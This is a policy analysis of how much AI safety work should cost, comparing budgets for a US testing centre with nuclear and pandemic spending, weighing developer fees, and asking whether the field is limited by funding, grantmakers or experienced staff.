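Other agencies' costs suggest this is reasonable. NIST's 2027 request would add 34 posts to the centre for $16 million, or $471,000 each. The Food and Drug Administration employed 5,153 full-time equivalents to review new medicines in 2025 and spent $1.76 billion on the work, or $341,000 each, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, charges $337 an hour for its specialists and expects 1,481 hours of direct work a year from each, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). At that rate, one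 specialist costs $499,000 a year.

IFP's figure could be slightly too high, because the multiplier of 1.8 already includes NIST's running costs and the 10% added for overhead may count some of them twice. Without that 10%, a post would cost $413,000. But the salary is too low for senior researchers, whom AI companies pay far more. The June draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would let the centre pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, which would help with recruitment but raise the average cost.

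Computing is the least certain item. A budget of $30,800 per person may be enough for a centre that mostly tests finished models, but researchers who train their own models or run large experiments could need many times more. The higher computing costs in this table are illustrations, and contract costs stay the same throughout.

| Computing per post | Total cost per post | Staff for $84 million | Staff for $2.39 billion | Staff for $11.7 billion |
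|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,800 | $454,000 | 185 | 5,300 | 26,000 |
| $385,000 | $809,000 | 104 | 3,000 | 14,500 |
| $1 million | $1.42 million | 59 | 1,700 | 8,200 |
| $5 million | $5.42 million | 15 | 440 | 2,200 |

If each technical researcher cost $5 million, a budget as large as the one for nuclear non-proliferation would support fewer of them than the field had in 2025. They would have far better equipment, though, so they would not necessarily do less research.

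### Three possible portfolios

The next table divides each budget among seven kinds of work. The $84 million column shows IFP's plan, which mostly funds testing but includes small amounts for some other activities. The amounts in the other two columns are assumptions, and a government could reasonably choose a different mix.

| Activity | Full US centre, $ million | Nuclear-sized budget, $ million | Pandemic-sized budget, $ million |
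|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing and standards | 84 | 250 | 500 |
| Outside audits | 0 | 115 | 250 |
| Alignment and interpretability research | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Security of AI companies | 0 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Technology to verify agreements | 0 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Incident response | 0 | 125 | 450 |
| Defences against AI-aided attacks | 0 | 350 | 4,000 |
| **Total** | **84** | **2,390** | **11,700** |

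### What $84 million would buy

With $84 million, the centre could regularly test the leading American and foreign models for dangerous abilities. It could also help set up a warning network in which banks, power companies and other essential services report AI-aided attacks so that others can fix the same weakness. About $7 million would be available for outside contracts and grants, some of which could support alignment or interpretability research. The plan includes some work on protecting AI companies' secrets, but no programme to verify international agreements.

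The centre might still be too small to enforce a testing law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory tests before a model's release. Under the proposal, a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline, so the rule would depend on the centre having enough staff. IFP's 39 monitoring and testing posts are about eight for each of the roughly five leading developers, and the same people would also have to cover Chinese models.

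### What $2.39 billion would buy

In the nuclear-sized portfolio, $250 million would pay for about 550 people to test models and write standards, three times as many as in IFP's plan. Some of them could work on detecting backdoors and making models harder to attack. IFP regards these as open research problems and thinks many more people could work on them before returns diminished.

Audits, unlike tests, examine the company as well as the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that government examiners check whether each large developer follows its own safety rules and whether those rules are good enough. They would cover five dangers: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. A permanent team would watch each developer, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The proposal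 includes no cost estimate. If ten examiners covered each danger at each of five developers, the government would need 250 people, at a cost of about $114 million a year.

Private auditors could do some of this work at the companies' expense. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need an assessment by a licensed verifier. The government would still have to license the verifiers and read their reports.

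The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants to start with government examiners, but expects they may eventually have too many models to examine alone. Proposals also differ on auditors' liability. The June draft would protect auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. That could attract more firms to the market. Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow limited protection only while the government examines the same risks itself, because an auditor protected from such claims has less reason to be careful.

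Alignment and interpretability research would receive $1 billion, enough for about 700 researchers with $1 million in computing each. That is about 28 times Redwood Research's grant of about $35 million a year. A sensible funder would spread the money across competing approaches, including AI control. McAleese found only 11 people working on AI control in 2025.

The $300 million for company security would pay for government teams that try to break into AI companies, with the companies' permission, and for research on more secure data centres. The companies would pay for their own guards and security software. A main aim would be to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. It is hard to judge how much this should cost. The June draft would have government auditors report on whether existing protections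 are sufficient.

Verification technology would let inspectors check whether a country or company was keeping to an agreed limit on AI development, ideally without seeing its trade secrets. Researchers might design chips that record how their owners use them, or build a test data centre where inspectors could practise. The $250 million is slightly more than NNSA spends on its non-proliferation and arms control programme, which includes work on verifying warheads. Much of the money would be wasted if governments never reached an agreement, but they may be less willing to sign one that nobody can check.

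Staffing one incident-response desk day and night takes six people, each working the NRC's 1,481 hours a year. An emergency centre with ten desks would need about 60 people and cost $27 million. The other $98 million would pay for about 215 investigators. They could review the reports required by the June draft, under which developers would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at risk.

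The last $350 million would help others defend themselves. Some could go to people who maintain free software used across the internet. The June draft would create a grant programme for them. The rest could pay to screen orders of synthetic DNA and to check security at hospitals and water companies.

If alignment researchers cost $1.42 million each and everyone else costs $454,000, this portfolio pays for about 3,800 people instead of 5,300. Having the money to pay that many people would not guarantee that the field could find them.

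### What $11.7 billion would buy

With a pandemic-sized budget, more of the money would go to equipment. Testing and audits would only about double, because there are few leading developers to examine. The $4 billion for alignment and interpretability would support 2,800 researchers with $1 million each in computing, or about 740 with $5 million each. The government could build its own secure data centres for the most dangerous experiments. If countries agreed to limits, it could also place inspectors and monitoring equipment at many sites.

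Another $4 billion would go to defences against AI-aided attacks. It could buy protective masks, equipment to detect new pathogens, and replacements for outdated software in hospitals and power stations. This is the easiest part of the budget to justify at such a scale, because the work is large and expensive. BARDA, the US agency that develops medical defences, estimates it alone needs $13.7 billion for 2027.

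But much of this spending would not count as AI safety. If half of the $4 billion went to biological defences, that $2 billion would count as pandemic preparedness, bringing the AI safety budget to $9.7 billion and the pandemic budget to $13.7 billion. A government that set out to match the two would still have a $4 billion gap. This makes the pandemic-sized budget a weaker target than the nuclear-sized one. To spend it, a government would have to buy huge amounts of computing or pay for defences that are useful with or without AI.

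### Taxes and donations

If the United States alone paid for these budgets through taxes, the full testing centre would cost each resident about 25 cents a year, the nuclear-sized portfolio $7, and the pandemic-sized one $34. The largest would be only 0.6% of federal discretionary spending.

The administration could also fund the full centre without waiting for Congress to increase its budget. IFP suggests moving money within NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. Raising the centre from $11 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the flexible part. That money would come from other NIST research, which the president and the House both want to cut. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, but it is poorly suited to paying permanent staff.

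Philanthropists could easily afford $84 million, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than ten times as much in 2026. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which donors and companies could support NIST. IFP thinks the foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships, but that the centre's core work would still need public money. Donors are better placed to fund the research in the nuclear-sized portfolio. Their commitments for 2026 may already be close to the $1 billion assumed for alignment and interpretability, although those commitments also cover policy work and training.

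### Fees on developers

US agencies commonly charge companies for their own regulation. The *Draft Report on User Fees* (2023), written for ACUS, a federal agency that studies how government works, found hundreds of such fees across dozens of agencies. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has proposed funding an AI regulator the way the FDA is funded.

Drug companies paid for 77% of the FDA's review of new medicines in 2025. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* sets the 2027 fee at $4.6 million for an application with clinical data, plus $416,857 a year for each approved product. The yearly fees are meant to raise 80% of the fee revenue, which gives the agency a steadier income than applications would. The FDA pools the fees, so a company does not pay the team that reviews its drug. By law, the FDA can collect the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of tax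 money on the reviews ($288 million in 2025), so Congress cannot leave the whole cost to the industry.

Nuclear companies pay an even larger share. The NRC plans to recover $819 million of its $972 million budget for 2026 from fees. About three-quarters of that comes from annual charges, and the rest from billing for particular jobs. Taxpayers cover some of the work that benefits people other than the licence holders, such as general security and support for state regulators.

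An AI regulator could divide its costs in the same way. In the nuclear-sized portfolio, developers might pay the $490 million for testing, audits and incident response, while taxpayers and donors paid for research and for defences that protect everyone. If five developers split the fee equally, each would pay $98 million. The table compares several possible fees with $3.3 billion a year, the lowest average development spending at which the FRONTIER Act would require a licensed verifier.

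| What fees would cover | Total, $ million a year | Each of five developers, $ million | Share of $3.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full US centre | 84 | 17 | 0.5% |
| Testing, audits and incident response | 490 | 98 | 3% |
| Whole nuclear-sized portfolio | 2,390 | 478 | 14% |
| Whole pandemic-sized portfolio | 11,700 | 2,340 | 70% |

The leading developers spend more than this minimum, so their real burden would be lighter. Even so, fees look like a good way to fund supervision but not to match spending on pandemic preparedness.

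Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will share the full cost of the state office that oversees them. A developer that does not pay its share cannot legally operate its most advanced models in the state. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

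Congress may be moving the other way. The June draft included $100 million a year and the power to charge fees. The July bill gives most of the work to a new official in the Commerce Department, who would have 180 days to write the main rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill authorises no money, gives the office no special power to hire experts and lets it charge only very limited fees. Congress could still fund the office through an ordinary appropriation, but the bill does nothing to make that more likely.

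Fees also have drawbacks. They can make a regulator's budget depend on how well its industry is doing, as happened with nuclear power. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) reported that the NRC's budget had fallen by more than 30% since the mid-2010s as plants closed and applications declined, and that its staff had shrunk by a quarter. With only five AI developers sharing the bill, the loss of one would raise the others' fees by 25% or leave the budget short. The Alliance also warned that fees burden new companies, which must pay before they earn anything. New York's revenue threshold largely avoids that problem.

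Private auditors may be reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes sending the fees through a fund run by the regulator and limiting how much of an auditor's revenue could come from one developer. But an auditor whose only clients were the five leading developers, all paying the same amount, would still get 20% of its revenue from each.

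## Is AI safety short of money or short of people?

Outside government, AI safety lacks experienced people more than money. Thousands of beginners want to join the field, and its largest funder expects to commit more than $1 billion this year. But few people can supervise the beginners, run growing organisations or judge which projects to fund. In government, the American testing centre's budget is too small, while the British one has money but can't match company pay. The evidence for this is thin, and much of it comes from organisations that fund or train people.

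### A test and its limits

One way to find the binding constraint, the input in shortest supply, is to ask whether an organisation would achieve more with another million dollars or another good hire. A research group with money in the bank but nobody to manage new staff would choose the hire, while a group with three excellent applicants and only one salary to offer would choose the money.

The test doesn't cleanly separate a shortage of money from a shortage of people, because money can attract people. If an organisation can't fill a post at $150,000 but could at $400,000, it is short of both. An employer can also create its own shortage by rejecting people who could do the job, in which case neither more money nor more applicants would help much.

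Two sources cover most of the field. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of published material on hiring. Its author had been in the field for only four months and warns that most of the material comes from a few people, mainly Coefficient Giving's staff on grantmaking and MATS on everything else. Because the review draws so heavily on MATS, it and the interviews can't independently confirm each other.

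Funders and training programmes both have something to gain from reporting a shortage of people. A funder that says it has too few staff is usually trying to hire, and a training programme benefits when employers want the people it trains. The funders Coefficient, Longview and SFF also all support MATS, a training programme. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as MATS's finding that employers may soon need fewer of the junior researchers it trains.

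### Researchers

The strongest evidence is for a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. According to the MATS interviews, each can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. This makes the shortage hard to fix, because beginners take longer to become supervisors when nobody supervises them.

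AI tools seem to be making the shortage of experienced staff worse. Interviewees reported that experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has designed a program badly, while juniors often accept the code and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Internal limits on headcount also stopped some of the larger organisations from hiring, even though they could have supervised more staff.

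Training has expanded greatly. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers to the field, count more than 20 research fellowships and expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, more than the entire workforce McAleese counted in 2025. Even so, the talent review found that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and Pivotal, a research fellowship, typically accepts about 3%.

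Those rates exaggerate how hard it is to get in, because the same people apply to several programmes, so they are weaker evidence of wasted talent than they seem. At an acceptance rate of 3%, 2,250 places would mean 75,000 applications. If each applicant sent ten, there would be only 7,500 applicants, and 30% of them would get a place. A typical newcomer also goes through three or four programmes in turn, so 2,250 fellowships could mean far fewer than 2,250 people.

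MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives a more detailed picture of one programme, the summer 2026 fellowship.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
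| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS mentors ranked 63 people who did not get an offer, so with more places the program could have taken 50% more fellows without going below the standard its mentors had already accepted. The number of good candidates is probably higher, since a mentor with one place has little reason to rank ten people. MATS also made its biggest cut before any mentor was involved, when it dropped 1,187 people based on language models' scores of their applications. According to the talent review, even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so some of those people would probably have done well.

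More money alone may not fix this. MATS (2026) offers fellows in its ten-week autumn programme $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. That is about $30,000 per fellow, excluding housing, travel and MATS's own staff. At that rate, a million dollars would cover about 33 fellows, but at the summer programme's ratio of about 120 fellows to 100 mentors, they would need 28 more mentors, who are the senior researchers employers can't find. Many fellowships also leave places empty because they consider too few applicants good enough, so funding more places would not necessarily fill them.

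MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 fellows went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation. Less prestigious programmes probably do worse, and this year's much larger group will be harder to place.

*There should be more AI safety orgs* already argued in 2023 that existing groups were growing too slowly to use the available talent and that people should start new ones. Its author had just started one and admitted to being biased. Funding has multiplied since then, but capable beginners still outnumber the jobs, which suggests that money alone doesn't create enough positions for them.

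### Operations, security and policy

Organisations say they find managers and organisers even harder to hire than researchers. Kairos and Constellation report that an advertisement for a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a non-research post may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom between zero and five are suitable. They count only about seven training programmes for non-research work, with around 300 fellows this year. They based their figures on experience and about 30 conversations with senior leaders, and published them while advertising a new programme to fill the gap.

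The size of the shortage depends on who counts as suitable. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers who know nothing about AI safety. For programme managers and people who build the field, Kairos and Constellation look for commitment to the cause and good knowledge of the field as well as general competence. That rules out most experienced managers, while most people who have the commitment and knowledge are too junior. Without a head of operations, an organisation may be unable to take on several researchers it could otherwise afford.

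One reader of the talent review disagreed that experienced field-builders barely exist elsewhere. Environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades, and the Sierra Club alone has chapters in every US state. The author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, partly because their job titles rarely mention field-building.

The reader has a point, because commitment and context can be learned. The author moved from organising effective altruism groups into AI safety through a six-month fellowship. If six months is enough for an experienced organiser, then at a salary of $150,000 a year the training costs $75,000 in salary per person, and a million dollars would train 13 people. In operations, unlike in senior research, money could plausibly fill the staffing gap within a year, provided employers were willing to recruit from outside their own circles.

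Kairos is an example of how far funding can get ahead of hiring. It raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years and reported that it had doubled in size in six months, planned to double again in the next six, and had ten open roles. According to the talent review, it had only three employees until spring 2026, so doubling may have meant hiring a handful of people.

Security specialists are also in demand. Nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for information security skills, according to an analysis cited in the review, and few programmes train people for this work. Companies can recruit from the much larger cybersecurity profession, so this shortage is easier to solve with money than that of alignment researchers. Models such as Mythos may also do some of the work, though nobody knows how much.

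AI policy is short of people who understand both AI and government. MATS's interviewees described technically strong candidates who did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. People learn most of this by working in government rather than by reading about it. Jobs are also tied to places such as Washington and Brussels, and some require citizenship, security clearance or a law degree. The review found roughly 15 to 20 policy fellowships, at least a few of which had unfilled places.

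The evidence on policy is the weakest of the three. MATS did only a few interviews about governance, and the most comprehensive public account of what employers want dates from 2023. An organisation that needs a former congressional aide and one that needs a legal researcher could both report a "policy talent shortage", even though the two jobs require largely different skills.

Founders may be scarce too, but the review found no solid evidence either way. Its author guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is an open call for founders, and the funder thinks many employees of the leading AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects. But founding an organisation is risky, and researchers in AI safety have at least as much status as the people who run organisations, so a good researcher has little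 reason to start one.

### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

Grantmakers find, check and recommend projects for funding. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people do this work for AI safety worldwide, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles are included. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Hazell had just left Coefficient, and remembered seeing proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them, even though they were probably good enough to fund.

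Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient wrote in a May forum post that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that most of that money was held up by a shortage of people to find and vet projects. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

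If hiring one good grantmaker means $30 million can be granted a year earlier, the hire is worth more than $1 million but much less than $30 million, because without the hire the money would be delayed, not lost. Suppose a dollar granted this year does 10% more good than one granted next year. Granting the $30 million a year earlier is then worth about $3 million. If the difference is only 3%, the hire is worth about $1 million.

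A good grantmaker can also change what gets proposed. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025), a member of Coefficient's technical team, describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 to pay for computing. After several conversations, the researcher and a colleague instead received $1 million and later founded Theorem, a company working on proving software correct. They told Mendel they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

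Mendel also provides the best evidence that a shortage of staff time was limiting funding. Coefficient's technical team tripled in a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. In the team's judgement, each dollar did about as much good as before. If good projects had been running out, the extra grants should have done less good per dollar. But the team was judging its own grants within a year, before most of the research could have produced results.

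### The case against hiring more grantmakers

In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Marcus Abramovitch doubted that there were too few grantmakers. Abramovitch extended McAleese's count to about 1,400 people in AI safety and assumed 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten employees, each grantmaker has to follow only about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, and renewing a grant to an established group should not take long.

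The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of grantmakers and adds the range of philanthropic commitments for 2026, $0.85 billion to $1.85 billion.

| Grantmakers | Workers for each grantmaker | Money for each grantmaker, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 47 | 28–62 |
| 50 | 28 | 17–37 |
| 60 | 23 | 14–31 |
| 90 | 16 | 9–21 |

A grantmaker therefore handles a lot of money but few people. This is because philanthropists are committing between $0.6 million and $1.3 million per worker in the field, although some of it is for later years. Muehlhauser's figure of $30 million per grantmaker could mean that grantmakers are scarce, but it could equally mean that there are few people to fund.

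A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio should instead count everyone who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. The grantmaker added that grantmakers spend much of their time drawing those people in, advising existing groups and helping to start new ones. Abramovitch answered that if money is available but projects are lacking, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and work on projects themselves.

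Another commenter, Aaron Scher, thought the field had plenty of money and too few strong applicants. If so, extra grantmakers are useful mainly if they can create good projects that would not otherwise exist, and Scher had seen no evidence that they reliably can. Theorem is one example in the grantmakers' favour, but Coefficient chose which successes to publish.

New projects also need staff, and may draw them from existing projects. Resolution, for instance, recruited researchers from the research group Timaeus and from UK AISI's alignment team. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of Resolution's grant is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient was evidently unsure that Resolution could find enough people to use all the money.

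### Could funders simply give more to groups they know?

The blogger Scott Alexander had a more practical objection, which was that any idle money could go to well-known organisations. He named five (Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell) that could each use an extra $10 million and would probably do some good with it, though he admitted that this was only a quick list. SFF already works this way. It hires people, sometimes including Alexander, to look into applicants for a month or two, and then directs millions of dollars to them. Coefficient could do the same if this works, and SFF should stop if it doesn't.

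Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good group might still lack money: it might want to depend less on Coefficient, its extra spending might be useful but fall below Coefficient's standard, it might only recently have become able to spend more, or it might be waiting for someone at Coefficient to review it. SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas Coefficient wanted many of its new hires to plan strategy and set up organisations, which takes longer. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

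Alexander's five proposed grants of $10 million would have totaled $50 million, only 5% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. Two of Muehlhauser's four reasons, the queue and the lack of time to keep reassessing groups, also support the claim that staff are scarce.

It is harder to say whether Coefficient Giving's standard is too high. If money would otherwise sit in an account, the only loss from making a fairly good grant is what the same money could have achieved later. Coefficient argues that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to expand. It also expects new donors. Its chief executive has spoken of about $40 billion a year in new giving, which essentially restates Nan Ransohoff's May estimate, according to the technology news site TNW. If that money arrives, there is even less reason to save today's money for later.

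Funders still have good reasons to refuse some projects. A badly run project could do harm, and even a small grant brings legal and administrative work. In a field short of experienced people, a mediocre project can also take staff away from a better one. This loss of staff is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in the grant's budget.

### Lowering the bar

Funders could also spend less time checking each grant. When a commenter suggested this, Hazell replied in June that AI safety funders were already checking less thoroughly than a year before. Coefficient has since said that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It has also turned to larger grants, and most of its grants above $20 million, counting those for biosecurity, date from 2026.

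In August alone, Coefficient committed as much to AI safety as in all of 2025. Staff time per dollar is therefore not fixed. The shortage of grantmakers did not stop the total from growing, but it probably affects which projects get funded. A $50,000 grant to an unknown researcher can take as long to check as a large grant to a familiar group, so small and unusual projects lose out most when time is short. Coefficient also avoids some categories of work because of limits on what it can support. For a group in one of those categories, another million dollars could easily matter more than another applicant.

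Smaller funds can fill some of that gap without many full-time staff. Manifund lets independent "regrantors" choose which projects to support, and some grants go through within days. One reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested that Coefficient let more people make very small grants, then give larger budgets to those who chose well. This would give Coefficient better evidence about future grantmakers than a written test does, but some of the small grants would be wasted.

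Coefficient could also hire less selectively. In his post, Muehlhauser extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. But Coefficient received more than 1,500 applications for the grantmaking and senior generalist roles, according to a rejection email that an applicant later posted. Applicants were angry, and some doubted that there was any shortage of people.

Muehlhauser argued in defence that managers have little time and that a hire below the required standard would take up too much of it. Coefficient therefore often hires fewer people in a round than it planned. It did not always require experience, since four people on Muehlhauser's team had joined straight from university or during or soon after graduate school. A reader noted that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford.

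The number of applications is weak evidence of how many applicants could do the job, but Coefficient needs only a few who can. If 1% of the 1,500 were capable, that would be 15 people, between a quarter and a half of Hazell's estimate for the whole world. Small mistakes in selection could therefore explain much of the shortage. Coefficient's own staff partly concede this. Mendel feared that a much lower hiring standard would do slow, widespread damage, but acknowledged that the team might be making the wrong trade-off. Hazell thought Coefficient had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

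### Government

The American testing centre is short of money. It has at most $10 million for 2026. Each post costs about $470,000, so another million dollars would pay for two more people. Finding them would take time, but the centre can't start looking until it has the budget for their posts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more money, but it is limited in what it can pay each person. Its *Misuse Red Team* (2026), a job advertisement for researchers who try to defeat AI models' safeguards, lists the full pay scale.

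| Level | Base salary, £ | Technical allowance, £ | Total, £ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39,850 | 25,150–35,150 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 4 | 47,355 | 37,645–47,645 | 85,000–95,000 |
| 5 | 61,620 | 43,380–53,380 | 105,000–115,000 |
| 6 | 74,605 | 50,395–60,395 | 125,000–135,000 |
| 7 | 74,605 | 70,395 | 145,000 |

The technical allowance lets the institute pay more than the base salary, nearly doubling it at the top level. The government also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, which adds about £21,600 and brings the top package to roughly £167,000 ($222,000). AI companies offer their most sought-after researchers packages worth millions of dollars a year, largely in shares. A $2 million annual package would be about nine times the most UK AISI can pay below its senior leadership.

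The institute could afford somewhat higher salaries. Giving 20 senior researchers another £100,000 each would cost £2 million, or 3% of its £66 million budget. That still would not match what the companies pay, but it might persuade a few people to stay. The main limit is how much more the government is willing to pay them than other civil servants.

UK AISI has nevertheless hired more than 100 technical staff. It offers them access to models before release, plenty of computing power and direct contact with the prime minister's office. Some researchers will accept much lower pay in return for these, especially if they want to influence policy or don't want to work for an AI company.

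Government and industry also want some of the same senior people. In September 2026 Matt Clifford resigned as chair of the British research agency ARIA over a role at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The case raised concerns about conflicts of interest, but it is not evidence that public salaries are too low.

Philanthropy can also draw people out of government. The researchers who left UK AISI's alignment team for Resolution were already working on AI safety, so their move added nobody to the field. They may get more done at Resolution because it has a large grant to spend on computing. But UK AISI now has to replace them from the same small group of experienced alignment researchers that Resolution is trying to hire.

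## How fast could the field absorb a large increase?

The AI safety workforce could plausibly grow from about 1,450 people today to between 2,500 and 6,300 in three years. Budgets can rise faster, but some of the extra money would go into higher pay or sit unspent. AI agents already do certain kinds of safety research for a few dollars an hour, although experienced people still have to choose the problems and check the results.

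### Why ten times the money buys fewer than ten times the people

Extra money can raise pay without adding anyone to the field when employers recruit from the same small group, as when Resolution hires alignment researchers from UK AISI and UK AISI then looks for replacements. Suppose 1,000 specialists earn $200,000 each, and a second thousand will join only for $400,000. Employers can rarely pay newcomers twice as much as the people who train them, so everyone ends up on $400,000. The total pay bill rises from $200 million to $800 million, and a third of the increase goes to people who already worked in the field.

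Economists describe this with the elasticity of labour supply, e, which is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1%. In the example, e is 1. If staff numbers are proportional to pay raised to the power e, and the budget is pay multiplied by staff, then:

staff are proportional to budget^(e/(1+e))

If a 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more workers (e = 1), the number of workers grows with the square root of total spending on pay. Ten times the money would then hire about 3.2 times as many people, each earning about 3.2 times as much.

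| Elasticity, e | Staff if the budget doubles | Staff if the budget rises tenfold | Pay if the budget rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.3 | × 2.2 | × 4.6 |
| 1 | × 1.4 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
| 2 | × 1.6 | × 4.6 | × 2.2 |
| 4 | × 1.7 | × 6.3 | × 1.6 |

Public and philanthropic funders provide AI safety with roughly $0.95 billion to $2.06 billion a year. If the number of people working in the field rises in proportion to pay (e = 1), adding $2.39 billion a year, the size of the US nuclear non-proliferation budget, would bring in about 700 to 1,300 more people. At today's cost per post, the same money would pay for 5,300.

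That is somewhat too pessimistic, because the formula treats the whole budget as pay. The price of computing and office space doesn't rise just because researchers are scarce. If computing and office space make up half the cost of a post at the start and e = 1, a tenfold increase in the budget pays for four times as many people.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this effect in American wage data. Goolsbee noted that most research spending goes to salaries and that the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. When the government spent more on research, scientists' wages rose significantly, especially for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others in defence-related fields. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30–50% too high. In the formula, that corresponds to an e between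 2 and 3.3, so ten times the money would pay for 4.6 to 5.9 times as many people.

Goolsbee also found that public funding crowds out private research, because companies without government money have to pay the higher wages too. In AI, the lost private research would matter less if the engineers who moved had been making models more capable. But AI companies can outbid almost anyone for the people they want to keep.

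AI safety's own growth is weak evidence for a lower e. Funding rose about 2.6-fold between 2024 and 2025, based on Coefficient's figure for its own 2024 grants, while staff probably grew by no more than 40%. This implies an e of about 0.5, but the true value is probably higher because much of the money was for later years and organisations take months to hire.

The formula also fails when the pool of specialists grows. Training adds people who will work at current pay. Employers can also recruit from larger professions, such as cybersecurity, without pushing up wages there, because AI safety hires so few people. Some capable applicants are already available, including the 63 people whom MATS's mentors ranked for summer 2026 but who got no place. To employ them, the field needs more posts and supervisors rather than higher pay.

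However, training also limits how fast the field can grow. If every experienced researcher takes on one newcomer for two years, and every newcomer stays and learns to supervise others, the number of experienced researchers doubles every two years, or grows 41% a year. If only half the newcomers stay, growth falls to 22% a year.

### What earlier surges of money bought

The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, doubled from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. It grew 15% a year in a field that already had a very large trained workforce. Even so, *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, found no dramatic increase in high-quality research and found that the doubling made some existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

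Problems began when the growth stopped. Congress almost froze the budget after 2003, and inflation reduced its value by about a tenth over the next five years. Universities had hired many young researchers on temporary grants, and those researchers then needed grants of their own. The share of grant applications that succeeded fell from about 30% in 2003 to 20% in 2006.

The quality of research is hard to measure, and nobody knows what medicine would have achieved without the doubling, so the case is better evidence about the slump than about the value of the extra work. AI safety could suffer a worse slump because it relies on a few donors, many of its new posts depend on grants lasting two or three years, and much of the money promised for later is in AI shares.

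Biodefence research grew far more quickly. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, NIH's spending on it rose from about $50 million a year to more than $1.5 billion within three years. A doctorate takes longer than that, so most of the new work must have gone to trained scientists who switched from other subjects. In 2005, more than 700 microbiologists complained about the shift in an open letter. They counted 33 grants for research on six likely biological weapons between 1996 and 2000, and 497 between 2001 and early 2005, while grants for other microbes had fallen. NIH replied that the biodefence money had not come out of other research.

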